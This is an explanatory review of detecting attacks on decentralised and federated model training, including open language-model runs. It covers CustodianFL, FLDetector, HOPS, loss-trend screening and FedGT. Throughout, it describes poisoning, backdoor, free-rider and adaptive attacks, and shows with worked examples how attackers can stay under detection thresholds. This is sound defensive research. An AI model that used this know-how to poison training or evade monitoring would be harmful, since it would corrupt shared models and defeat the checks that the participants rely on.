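# Detecting attacks on decentralised AI training while the training runs

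## How decentralised training is attacked, and what timely detection means

Decentralised training builds one machine-learning model on computers that belong to many different parties. Each participant does part of the work on its own hardware, sends the result over a network and gets back an improved model. Phone owners or hospitals can take part without handing over their data, and people who own a few graphics processors (GPUs) can pool them to train a model too large for any one of them. Because nobody controls all the machines, any participant can send wrong results, by accident or on purpose, and everyone else then builds on them. A useful check has to identify the sender while training is still running, and use few enough resources that pooling the machines is still worthwhile.

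Open runs are now large enough for attacks to be a practical problem. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the internet, and none needed prior approval. Two earlier internet runs used for comparison, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. That run was not fully open, because Pluralis Research, the company behind it, operated a gatekeeper that verified each newcomer's software and kept several roles for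 its own machines.

### One round of training

Federated learning, the best-known form of decentralised training, goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) and their *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train on the text and photos that people keep on their phones. A central server holds the current model. At the start of a round it picks a random fraction of the participants, called clients in this literature, and sends each of them a copy. Each client trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the changed model. The server then takes a weighted average,

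w(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ,

where wₖ is the model from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total over the clients in the round. The next round begins from w(new). Because all clients start from the same model, averaging the models comes to the same thing as averaging the changes they made. Such a change is the client's update, and combining the updates is aggregation.

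Clients train locally for many steps before sending an update because this reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and they found that local training reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But it also makes updates harder to check, since each one combines many steps that the server has no record of, on data that the server does not have. Honest updates also differ from one another because people type and photograph different things (data heterogeneity). Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. McMahan and colleagues noted that clients might send corrupted updates in a real deployment, but they left this problem out of their study.

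### Without a server, and with a model in pieces

Without a central server, someone else has to do its jobs, and both the Covenant-72B and Agora runs still relied on trusted parties for some of them. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploads its update to online storage, a validator selects which updates to use, and all participants download the same selection and compute the same average. In Agora, the machines find one another through a directory spread across the network, but only Pluralis's own machines compute the averages, because part of the result would be lost if a contributor left halfway through.

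Federated learning uses data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model, works on different data, and sends an update once per round. When the model no longer fits on one participant's machine, pipeline parallelism splits it into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each stage to a different machine. The first stage processes a batch of text and passes its intermediate values, called activations, to the second, and so on through the last stage. Correction signals (the gradients of those activations) then travel back along the same path, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers.

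*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) explains why defences for federated learning do not carry over to pipeline training. A server that receives twenty updates can look for an outlier, but a stage in a single pipeline receives only one set of activations from the stage before it and has nothing to compare them with. Even if every value is zero, the stage cannot establish whether someone tampered with them. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do, so comparing them with an average is less informative. Because values pass between machines at every stage boundary, checking each exchange adds more overhead as the pipeline grows longer. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a small corruption in an early stage can grow as it passes through the model and cross an alarm threshold only several stages later, where an honest machine appears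 to be responsible.

Large open runs can combine both kinds of parallelism. Agora split its model into seven stages and had several machines hold copies of each, so the copies could again be compared. Combining the two also gives an attacker two routes into the model. A false activation reaches the next stage immediately, while false weights spread to the other copies of a stage only when the copies average their parameters. In Agora, they did this every 20 steps, averaging 5 per cent of the parameters each time.

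### What the attackers want

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way. The term comes from older work on unreliable computer networks, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) counts stalled processes and badly distributed data among the causes. A detector can therefore show that a machine's output is abnormal without showing malice. The attacker's aim still matters when choosing a detector, because attacks with different aims leave different traces.

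Some attackers want to stop the training from working. Lu and colleagues kept a language model from converging, even after many iterations, by flipping the signs of the values passed between stages or adding noise to them. Dolatabadi and colleagues list further variants: sending a constant, sending random numbers, multiplying the true values by some factor, or resending values from earlier steps. Their subtlest variant adds noise small enough to stay within the normal spread of values from honest participants. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker knows the detection method and shapes its contributions to pass.

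Other attackers want the reward without doing the work. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the free rider, a client with no data who makes up updates to collect payment or the right to use the finished model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, described the simplest version, in which the free rider sends back the model it received, unchanged. Simple checks at the server expose this, so they also studied free riders who disguise themselves with random changes. They proved that under such attacks the training can still converge to the model that the honest participants would have produced, so someone who watches only for damage to the model may miss the attack. The problem is greater when participants earn money, as they did in the Covenant-72B run.

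An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the training to succeed and the model to behave normally except when a chosen trigger appears in its input. The model's general quality is therefore weak evidence of whether it has a backdoor.

The server can also be the attacker. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that clients need "some trust of the server", and Blanchard and colleagues assume the server is reliable. An update can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple text model, the update's non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. A dishonest server can also alter the model it sends out so that the clients' updates leak more than they otherwise would, in which case the clients have to do the checking.

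Any of these attackers may also use many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists Sybil attacks as a threat. They are especially worrying in open runs, because many defences rely on an honest majority and a new identity may cost almost nothing.

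### Limiting the damage and naming the sender

Suppose three participants each send a change for one parameter. The honest values are 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 3. If the second participant is hostile and wants the average to be −10, it can send −36 instead of 3, since (2 − 36 + 4) / 3 = −10. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as it should have moved in the right one. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines the updates by any weighted sum with no zero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can produce any result it chooses. An attacker who does not know them can still ruin the average by sending a very large value.

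Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few bad updates cannot move very far. Two rules recur throughout the literature:

- The component-wise median, which *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) credits to Yin and colleagues, takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, measured by the sum of squared distances.

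In the example, the median of −36, 2 and 4 is 2, which is tolerable. Krum would need more participants, because its guarantee for f attackers among n participants requires 2f + 2 < n, or at least five participants for one attacker. The guarantee also requires that honest updates vary little and come from the same data distribution, and federated learning on phones does not meet the second condition. In practice, many people prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

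None of this detects an attack. Under the median, the attacker still moves the result from 3 to 2, can do so again in every round, and keeps its place in the run and its pay. A free rider who sends 0 has the same effect under both rules, since the average and the median of 0, 2 and 4 are both 2. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel an attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but would first have to know who the attacker is. Detection identifies the attacker, so the server can exclude it. It also works well alongside limits on each update's influence. The Covenant-72B run scored its participants and also scaled each update relative to the median size. Used as a simple cap in the example, such a limit would turn −36 into −4 and the average into about 0.67, which is still a poor result, but the attacker could no longer set it to any value it chose.

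Robust rules also work against honest participants whose data is unusual. Their updates are unusual too, so a median discards them just as it discards an attack. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues name differences between clients' data as a condition that weakens robust aggregation. These differences also make it harder to accuse anyone fairly.

### When the verdict comes

A detector can flag a bad update before it enters the average. The update then never affects the model, but all participants may have to wait for the check. Lu and colleagues report that their framework catches a tampering stage within the same iteration every time. It does this by repeating work, which Dolatabadi and colleagues say uses half of the computing resources.

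Detection can also come some rounds after the attack. A validator may collect evidence over several rounds, or check only a random sample of the work, which may not include the attacker's for some time. This takes less computation and is fairer to participants who have one bad round, but the model absorbs corrupted updates in the meantime. The harm from this delay depends on the attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks on split models do their damage within a few iterations, too fast for occasional sampling to catch in time. With a free rider, the main harm from a ten-round delay is ten rounds of undeserved pay.

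Detection can also come after the run, from an audit of the records or of the finished model. By then the computing time has been used (40 days in Agora's case), and the owners can only repair the model, train again from an older saved copy, or discard it.

Near-real-time detection covers the first two cases, but the second counts only if the verdict arrives early enough to save the run by excluding the attacker and, if necessary, going back to a recent saved copy. This condition does not set a fixed number of rounds. Many systems mix the two cases. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, ban a machine at once if its signal deviates by more than 100 times the permitted amount. A smaller deviation counts as one violation, and they ban the machine after five.

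### Measuring a detector

Detection latency is the number of rounds, or the time, between an attacker's first corrupted contribution and the attacker's exclusion. The choice of unit matters because rounds vary widely in length. In the Covenant-72B run, a round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so five rounds would take about an hour and three quarters. Five steps may pass far more quickly in a system that updates the model after every batch, which gives an attacker more chances per hour to submit corrupted contributions.

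Overhead is the extra computation, communication or waiting that a check adds to undefended training. If a check made every participant in the Covenant-72B run wait one more minute per round, the run would take nearly 5 per cent longer. If a second machine repeated all the work, the run would need twice the computing. A method can add a lot of one kind of overhead and little of another. For example, a validator with its own GPU might not slow any participant down, but someone would still have to pay for the GPU.

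Precision is the share of accused participants who are guilty, and recall is the share of guilty participants who are accused. Suppose a run has 100 participants, 10 of them attackers, and a detector accuses 12 participants, 9 of them attackers. Its precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 9/10, or 90 per cent. If the accused are banned, one attacker remains in the run and three honest participants are removed. Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is about 82 per cent. The F1 score does not show which kind of error occurred. In a volunteer run, a wrongful ban reduces the available computing power, while a single missed attacker may be enough to spoil the model.

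Both figures also depend on how long the detector has been running. If a check wrongly flags an honest machine at 1 per cent of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags the machine at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A rule that bans on the first flag would therefore soon remove the honest participants. To avoid this, Dolatabadi and colleagues allow five violations and take one off the count after 100 clean steps in a row. The same leniency lets an attacker that keeps its deviations mild make at least four attempts without being banned.

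## Screening client updates in federated learning

A server in ordinary federated learning can compare a client's update with the other updates in the round, the current model, or the client's past updates. These comparisons take little compute compared with training, but they require the server to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It is hard to decide how much difference is too much, because honest clients' updates also differ.

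### CustodianFL: a quick check, then a full one

Robust aggregation interferes with training in every round, although most rounds contain no attack. Han, Wu and colleagues object in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2026) that this discards honest clients' work without any benefit. Their detector, CustodianFL, runs a quick check in every round and a fuller one only if the quick check finds something suspicious.

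The quick check uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A similarity of 1 means the lists point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The server compares the model each client returns with the global model from the previous round and with the last model from the same client that passed screening. Low similarity to the global model suggests that the client is diverging from the direction of training, while low similarity to its own earlier model suggests that its behaviour has changed. If any similarity falls below a threshold γ, the server runs the full check on every client in that round. Otherwise it averages the models as usual.

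In the full check, the server measures the distance between each client's model and the previous global model,

ℓᵢ = ‖wᵢ − w(global)‖,

and works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances across the round. It then drops every model whose distance exceeds μ + λσ, where λ sets how strict the check is. The first round has no previous global model, so the server runs the full check automatically and uses MultiKrum to build a substitute.

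To save computation, both checks use only the second-to-last layer. In the network that Han and colleagues trained on handwritten characters, that layer holds 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters. They chose it because its weights have a larger norm than those of most other layers, which they take as a sign that it represents the whole model reasonably well.

CustodianFL removes a model that fails before it enters the average, so in that sense it has no delay. But it removes only the model, not the client, so the sender can try again in the next round. It also does not catch the simplest free rider, who sends back an unchanged copy of the global model. That copy has a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0, and the full check only removes models that are too far away.

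### Choosing the threshold

Han and colleagues call their cut-off the 3σ rule, because 99.7 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Taken literally, the rule could never flag any client in most of their experiments, which had ten clients. An extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so none of n values can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.85 for ten clients.

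Several attackers raise the cut-off further. Suppose six honest clients each have a distance of 1 and four attackers each have a distance of 10. The mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation about 4.65, so the attackers are 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With λ = 3, the cut-off is 18.5 and all four attackers pass. With λ = 0.5, it is 6.9, which catches all four without flagging any honest clients.

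Han and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 3, with four attackers among ten clients for 100 rounds, and found that 0.5 worked best. When the attackers sent random weights, the reported score implies that the check caught all 400 bad models and removed none of the 600 honest ones.

Setting λ = 0.5 is a problem when the full check runs and there is no attack. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, about 31 per cent of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so a false alarm would remove about three of the round's ten clients. Han and colleagues prove that the chance of removing an honest client is at most e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π)). This limit is about 0.15 per cent at λ = 3 but 70 per cent at their default of λ = 0.5, where it guarantees very little.

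Honest clients are therefore safe only as long as the quick check raises few false alarms. With γ = 0.5, the check was correct at least 93 per cent of the time for every attack that Han and colleagues tried. But that test had four attackers in every round, so it mostly measures how often the check detects an attack. For label flipping, where attackers train on deliberately mislabelled data, they changed λ from 0.5 to 2 and described this as a tighter boundary, although a higher λ removes fewer clients. A server that does not know which attack it faces would have no basis for choosing between the two values of λ.

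### What Han and colleagues tested

The default experiments used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, divided unevenly among ten clients. Others used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets and a collection of Shakespeare's text, and one series used up to 100 clients. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the clients were attackers. In some tests they attacked in only 10, 40 or 70 of the 100 rounds. They sent random weights, sent all zeros, flipped labels, or tried to replace the global model with one containing a backdoor. Han and colleagues plot the accuracy of the resulting models but do not tabulate it. They report that it was close to the accuracy without an attack and higher than with five robust aggregation methods. On the Shakespeare task, the model trained with MultiKrum stopped learning, which they attribute to MultiKrum discarding clients that the model needed.

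However, random weights and zeros are easy to spot because they look nothing like a trained model. CustodianFL's two measures, cosine similarity and distance, are much weaker against a small change in a harmful direction. The cosine compares whole layers of weights, and one round of training changes those weights only slightly. For example, if a model has two weights, (3, 4), an honest client might return (3.1, 4.1) and a hostile one might move the opposite way, to (2.9, 3.9). Both have a similarity to the old model of 0.99999 and a distance from it of 0.14, so neither check can distinguish them.

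Han and colleagues give no running time for the screening itself. It should be short, since it involves a few thousand weights per client.

### Letting clients verify the screening

Clients normally cannot check that the server screened them as promised. CustodianFL adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The server proves that it computed the similarities, distances and cut-off according to the published procedure, and no client sees another client's model.

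To produce the proof, the server has to express the screening as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. It first converts the weights to whole numbers by fixing the number of decimal places. Some operations need tricks to keep the circuit small:

- For a square root, the server supplies the answer x itself, and the circuit checks only that x² ≤ y and (x + 1)² ≥ y.
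- For a matrix product AB = C, the circuit picks a random vector v and checks that A(Bv) = Cv. With matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. The server derives v from a hash of the matrices, so it cannot choose a convenient one.

The server does nearly all of the added computation. On a cloud machine with 16 processor cores, generating a proof took 33 seconds for the FEMNIST network, 96 seconds for the text model and 100 seconds for ResNet-56, a deeper image network. The proof is 128 bytes long, and a client can verify it in 3 milliseconds. If clients require the proof before accepting the new model, the time to generate it is added to every round. The server could instead generate it during the next round, but clients would then discover any cheating slightly late.

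These times cover one layer. The text model's circuit was 2.9 times as large as the FEMNIST network's and took 2.9 times as long to prove. At that rate, a proof covering all 1.2 million weights of the FEMNIST network would take about 83 minutes, and that network is very small by current standards. Han and colleagues name proof time as an obstacle to wider use.

A valid proof does not show that the rule is a good one, and the proof can be valid even when the screening wrongly removes a client. The proof alone also does not show that the server used the models that the clients actually sent. To check that, the clients would need something like a published hash of every model. A dishonest server can also cheat outside the screening, by altering the models it sends out.

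### FLDetector: predicting a client's next update

FLDetector dates from 2022 and takes a different approach. It assumes that an honest client's updates change in a predictable way as the global model moves, while a client that makes up its updates will not match the prediction. The server predicts client i's update in round t as

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H(t) · (w(t) − w(t−1)),

where gᵢ(t−1) is the client's previous update, treated as a gradient, and w(t) − w(t−1) is the latest change in the global model. H(t) estimates the Hessian, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The formula comes from the mean value theorem in calculus. With a single weight, suppose the last update was 4, the global model has since moved by −0.5, and H is 2. The prediction is 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3. A client that sends 3.1 has an error of 0.1, and one that sends −3 has an error of 6.

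The Hessian of a model with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so the server approximates it with L-BFGS, a standard method that works from a short history of past changes.

Honest clients train on random batches of data, so any single prediction of a client's update can be quite inaccurate. FLDetector therefore divides each client's error by the total error for the round and averages the result over the last N rounds. If these averages form two distinct groups, it flags the clients in the group with the larger errors as malicious.

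The averaging makes false accusations less likely but delays correct ones. Suppose N is 10 and an attacker's share of the total error jumps from 0.01, the same as everyone else's, to 0.05. After one bad round its average is still only 0.014. If the groups separate clearly only when the averages differ by 0.02, the attacker gets five bad updates into the model first. A cruder attack would show up sooner. FLDetector also needs some history before it can start. Han and colleagues object that this leaves the early rounds exposed, as well as any run where the server knows little about a client's past.

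*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributes this to differences between the clients' data. This happened even though comparing clients with their own past should, in principle, be fair to an honest client with unusual data. Judging from the formula, one possible reason is that FLDetector uses the same H for every client, while clients with different data have different Hessians, so an honest client with unusual data can look unpredictable. FLDetector could also miss a client that trains normally on mislabelled data, because that client sends genuine gradients for the wrong task, and these may follow the prediction as closely as other clients' gradients do.

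### Direction, singular values and reported loss

Newer detectors mostly keep the idea of looking for the odd one out, and change what they measure.

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the last layer of each client's gradient points in the same direction as the others. It assumes that nobody is attacking during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, which it calls safe rounds. In each of these rounds, the server splits the clients into two clusters, treats the denser one as normal, and records the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarities. After the safe rounds, the server rejects any client whose similarity lies too many standard deviations from that mean.

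The tests covered only label flipping and used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. On network traffic data, with a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, the model recognised 77 per cent of the examples in the class under attack. With Krum, the median or either of two other defences, it recognised less than 1 per cent. The gap was much smaller on pictures of clothing, at 92 per cent against 89 per cent with the best alternative. The calculation took between 0.12 and 0.36 seconds, compared with at most 0.03 seconds for the median.

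The safe rounds are the weak point because an open system cannot keep attackers out for 15 rounds, which is 30 per cent of the 50-round training run on the image sets. An attacker present from the start also helps to define what counts as normal. The meaning of similarity is open to dispute too. FoolsGold, an older defence, treats clients as suspicious if their updates are alike, on the theory that one attacker with many identities will send nearly the same update from each.

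HOPS, the Heterogeneity-Oblivious Poisoning Score, works on the small matrices that clients exchange when they train with LoRA. LoRA freezes a layer's original weights and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, found that A stayed much steadier than B when clients had different data, so HOPS uses only A. It computes A's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. It then calculates the share of their total that the five largest values hold, and the entropy of all the values' shares, which is high when the values are nearly equal.

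If three singular values are 8, 1 and 1, for example, the largest makes up 80 per cent of the total and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest makes up 40 per cent and the entropy is 1.09. Some attacks spread their changes over many directions and others concentrate them in a few, so HOPS adds up how far each client lies from the round's average, whether its changes are more spread out or more concentrated. Because HOPS uses only the singular values, it can compare clients whose networks have quite different structures.

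The server excludes every client whose score is above a chosen percentile, with the 95th as the suggested setting. With ten clients, this excludes at most one. Two of the ten clients attacked in each round of the experiments, so at that setting at least one attacker always got through. In a round without attackers, the server would normally exclude an honest client.

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, avoid looking at the updates at all. Each client also reports its training loss, a number that measures how wrong its model's predictions are, and the server computes the relative change since the last round:

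Δᵢ(t) = |ℓᵢ(t) − ℓᵢ(t−1)| / (ℓᵢ(t−1) + ε),

where ℓᵢ is now the reported loss and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large jump is suspicious, and so is a loss that hardly moves while it is still high, which might mean that the client is not training. The server then gives that client's updates less weight for a fixed number of rounds. This costs almost nothing. In a test with five clients on handwritten digits, the final accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging.

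But the one attacker in that test only falsified its reported loss. Plain averaging does not use reported losses, so it is hard to see why this would have harmed the undefended model. A client that sends a false update can also send a false loss. If it reports 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 in successive rounds, the loss changes by about 5 per cent each time, which looks normal, and the server has no data to check it against. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the most important case, a poisoned update sent with a believable loss. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* acknowledges a similar weakness in schemes where clients test models on their own data, which depend on the clients reporting their results truthfully. The loss trend could still help detect honest faults, since a client with a broken data pipeline has no reason to hide it.

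The server could measure the loss itself, but it has no client data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the server save the global models from the early rounds and construct artificial examples that would move a model along the same path. The server then runs every client's model on these examples. In one version, a client passes only if its loss is below the median, so the server flags about half the clients every time. With two attackers among ten clients, at least three of the five flagged clients would be honest. A second version groups the clients by loss and does not flag a fixed share of them. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) also measures loss at the server, but its experiments ran for only three rounds and gave all 20 clients the same mix of data. Its good results therefore don't show how well the method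 works over longer training or when clients have different mixes of data.

### When honest clients differ

All of these detectors need a baseline for normal behaviour, but honest updates vary more when clients hold different kinds of data. Suppose a detector flags any update whose size is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If honest updates have an average size of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off is 1.2. If more varied data raises the standard deviation to 0.5, the cut-off is 2, and an attacker can send an update twice the average size in every round without being flagged. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can also imitate a client with rare but legitimate data.

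Screening also wrongly flags some honest clients more often than others. A hospital that mainly treats one rare disease will send unusual updates in every round, so it will be flagged repeatedly. Allowing each client a few violations before a ban helps when errors are random, but here it only delays the hospital's removal. The model then loses data that no other client has. Dou and colleagues criticise existing detectors for often flagging many honest clients, especially when different kinds of attack happen together.

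Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes their distances roughly normal even when the clients' data differs, particularly with 30 clients or more. But the theorem concerns sums of many independent quantities, and one hospital could still differ from the others every time. Their usual setting also had only ten clients.

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences at different levels of heterogeneity. They divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller α gives each client a more lopsided mix of classes. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. Horus, their complete system, uses HOPS for detection.

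| Attack | α | Median | FLDetector | Horus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.5 | 47.6% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Label flipping | 0.1 | 37.7% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| LIE | 0.5 | 40.9% | 40.2% | 50.3% |
| LIE | 0.1 | 31.8% | 30.6% | 37.6% |
| Min-Max | 0.5 | 45.3% | 39.6% | 51.2% |
| Min-Max | 0.1 | 29.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |

These figures measure the trained model's accuracy, so they do not show how many attackers each method caught. Some of the fall at α = 0.1 would have happened without any attack, because lopsided data makes training harder. The clients also used two very different kinds of network, which FLDetector was not built for. Even so, FLDetector did slightly worse against LIE and Min-Max than the plain median, which does not try to identify attackers.

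### Attackers who know the check

The LIE and Min-Max attacks are designed to do damage with updates that stay close to the honest ones. LIE keeps its changes small compared with the normal spread, and Min-Max limits how far its updates are from those of other clients. *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks* reports that robust rules generally cope well with simple attacks such as label flipping, but an attacker who knows the rule can design updates to get past it. At α = 0.5, FLDetector's model was about 13 percentage points less accurate under LIE and Min-Max than under label flipping. Horus did better but still lost 6 to 7 points.

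CustodianFL normally compares clients with the previous global model, which every client has received, so an attacker can calculate its own score before sending anything. To make the check harder to predict, Han and colleagues offer a second version that uses MultiKrum to build the reference from the current round's models, after scaling them to a randomly chosen size. This version also compares complete models instead of one layer. With 40 per cent of the clients attacking, they again describe the accuracy as close to normal, but they say little about how the simulated attackers adapted, so it is hard to know how demanding the test was. The second version also needs more computation. MultiKrum has to compare every pair of clients, which means 45 pairs for ten clients and 4,950 for a hundred, and the proof times for a single layer no longer apply.

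Dou and colleagues keep their artificial examples on the server, where attackers cannot see them. But the server made those examples from global models that the clients also received, so a determined attacker could try to make similar ones.

Bhaskar and colleagues' system is designed to handle attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour. It penalises a client for several rounds after its last offence, so the client cannot regain its full influence by behaving well once. This limits how often an attacker can offend at full weight, provided that the server catches the offence.

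## Finding bad clients when the server cannot see their updates

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare one client with another. Researchers have tried two ways around this. The server can test the sums of small groups of clients and infer from the pattern of results which clients are attackers, or each client can prove that its hidden update obeys a rule.

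### Masks that cancel out

Bonawitz and colleagues published the first practical protocol, SecAgg, in 2017. As *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server sums the updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70. They send:

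- A: 2 + 50 + 20 = 72
- B: 3 − 50 + 70 = 23
- C: 4 − 20 − 70 = −86

The total is 9, the same as 2 + 3 + 4. If B is hostile and uses −36 instead of 3, it sends −16 and the total drops to −30. The server may notice that the total is strange, but −16 looks no more suspicious than 23 or −86. In a real system, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so every masked value is equally likely. Cosine similarities, distances and medians would then measure only random noise. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any parameters it likes.

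If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shares with A and B do not cancel. To allow for this, the other clients hold pieces of C's secret, which the server can use to rebuild those masks. But C may only be slow, and its update could arrive after the server has learned how to unmask it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a remedy in which each client also adds a private mask of its own. The other clients then help the server remove either the shared masks, if the client dropped out, or the private mask, if it did not. In the original protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask, so 1,000 clients need masks for 499,500 pairs. In a later version, SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few neighbours.

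### Testing groups of clients

Group testing is a way to find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. A laboratory mixes several samples, tests the mixture, and clears everyone in it if the result is negative. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to secure aggregation. It puts each client in one or more overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees one sum per group.

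Here is a small example with six clients and four groups, in which D is the attacker and the tests make no mistakes:

| Group | A | B | C | D | E | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | clean |
| 2 | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | bad |
| 3 | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | bad |
| 4 | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | clean |

Clean results for group 1 (A, B and C) and group 4 (C, E and F) leave D as the only suspect. With two attackers, the server may be unable to identify them. If A and D both attack, only group 4 is clean, and the server cannot tell which of A, B and D are attackers. If A and F attack, all four groups are bad and the server cannot clear anyone.

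Real tests also make mistakes. To test a group, FedGT's server scores the group's combined model on 100 validation examples that the server holds. It then clusters the groups by this score and by the main direction in which the models' last layers differ. The cluster with the best average score passes and all other groups fail, so at least one group always passes, even if every group contains an attacker. The scores can also be coarse. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a random sample of 100 pictures includes only about ten horses, and in a test for an attack on horses each of those pictures changes the score by about 10 percentage points.

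The decoder scores how suspicious each client is, assuming that each test is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Xhemrishi and colleagues offer two rules for using these scores to decide which clients to remove. The count rule (FedGT-n̂ₘ) estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and removes that many of the most suspicious clients. The threshold rule (FedGT-Δ) removes every client whose score is above a certain level. It misses fewer attackers than the count rule but removes more honest clients.

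### How well FedGT identifies attackers

The main experiments had 15 clients in eight groups of four, with up to five attackers, a setup meant to resemble a few hospitals or banks training together. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attackers labelled their pictures of horses as deer. The table shows how many horses the model mistook for deer after 30 rounds, using figures from the 2023 preprint of *FedGT*. RFA is a robust aggregation method that works under secure aggregation but does not identify attackers.

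| Defence | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Overall accuracy, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 17.6% | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| RFA | 5.4% | 11.1% | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, count rule | 4.8% | 4.3% | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, threshold rule | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Attackers known in advance | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack, but with five attackers it left the model's overall accuracy lower than with no defence, because it misjudged so many clients. Averaged over the different numbers of attackers, it misjudged about 28 per cent of the clients on CIFAR-10, while the count rule misjudged about 18 per cent. A detector that never accused anyone would have misjudged 17 to 20 per cent, the average share of attackers. FedGT therefore makes no fewer mistakes than doing nothing, but it misses fewer attackers and falsely accuses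 more honest clients. This is worthwhile when honest clients all have similar data and the model can spare a few of them.

The trade-off is worse when clients' data differs. On ISIC2019, a set of skin images that the experimenters divided unevenly among clients, the attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. The threshold rule misjudged about six of the 15 clients. With five attackers, it reduced the share of melanomas mistaken for moles from 38.7 to 17.7 per cent, but balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 60.3 to 54.9 per cent. The count rule did better overall, with 22.7 per cent of melanomas mistaken and a balanced accuracy of 61.4 per cent. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that their test relies on honest clients behaving alike.

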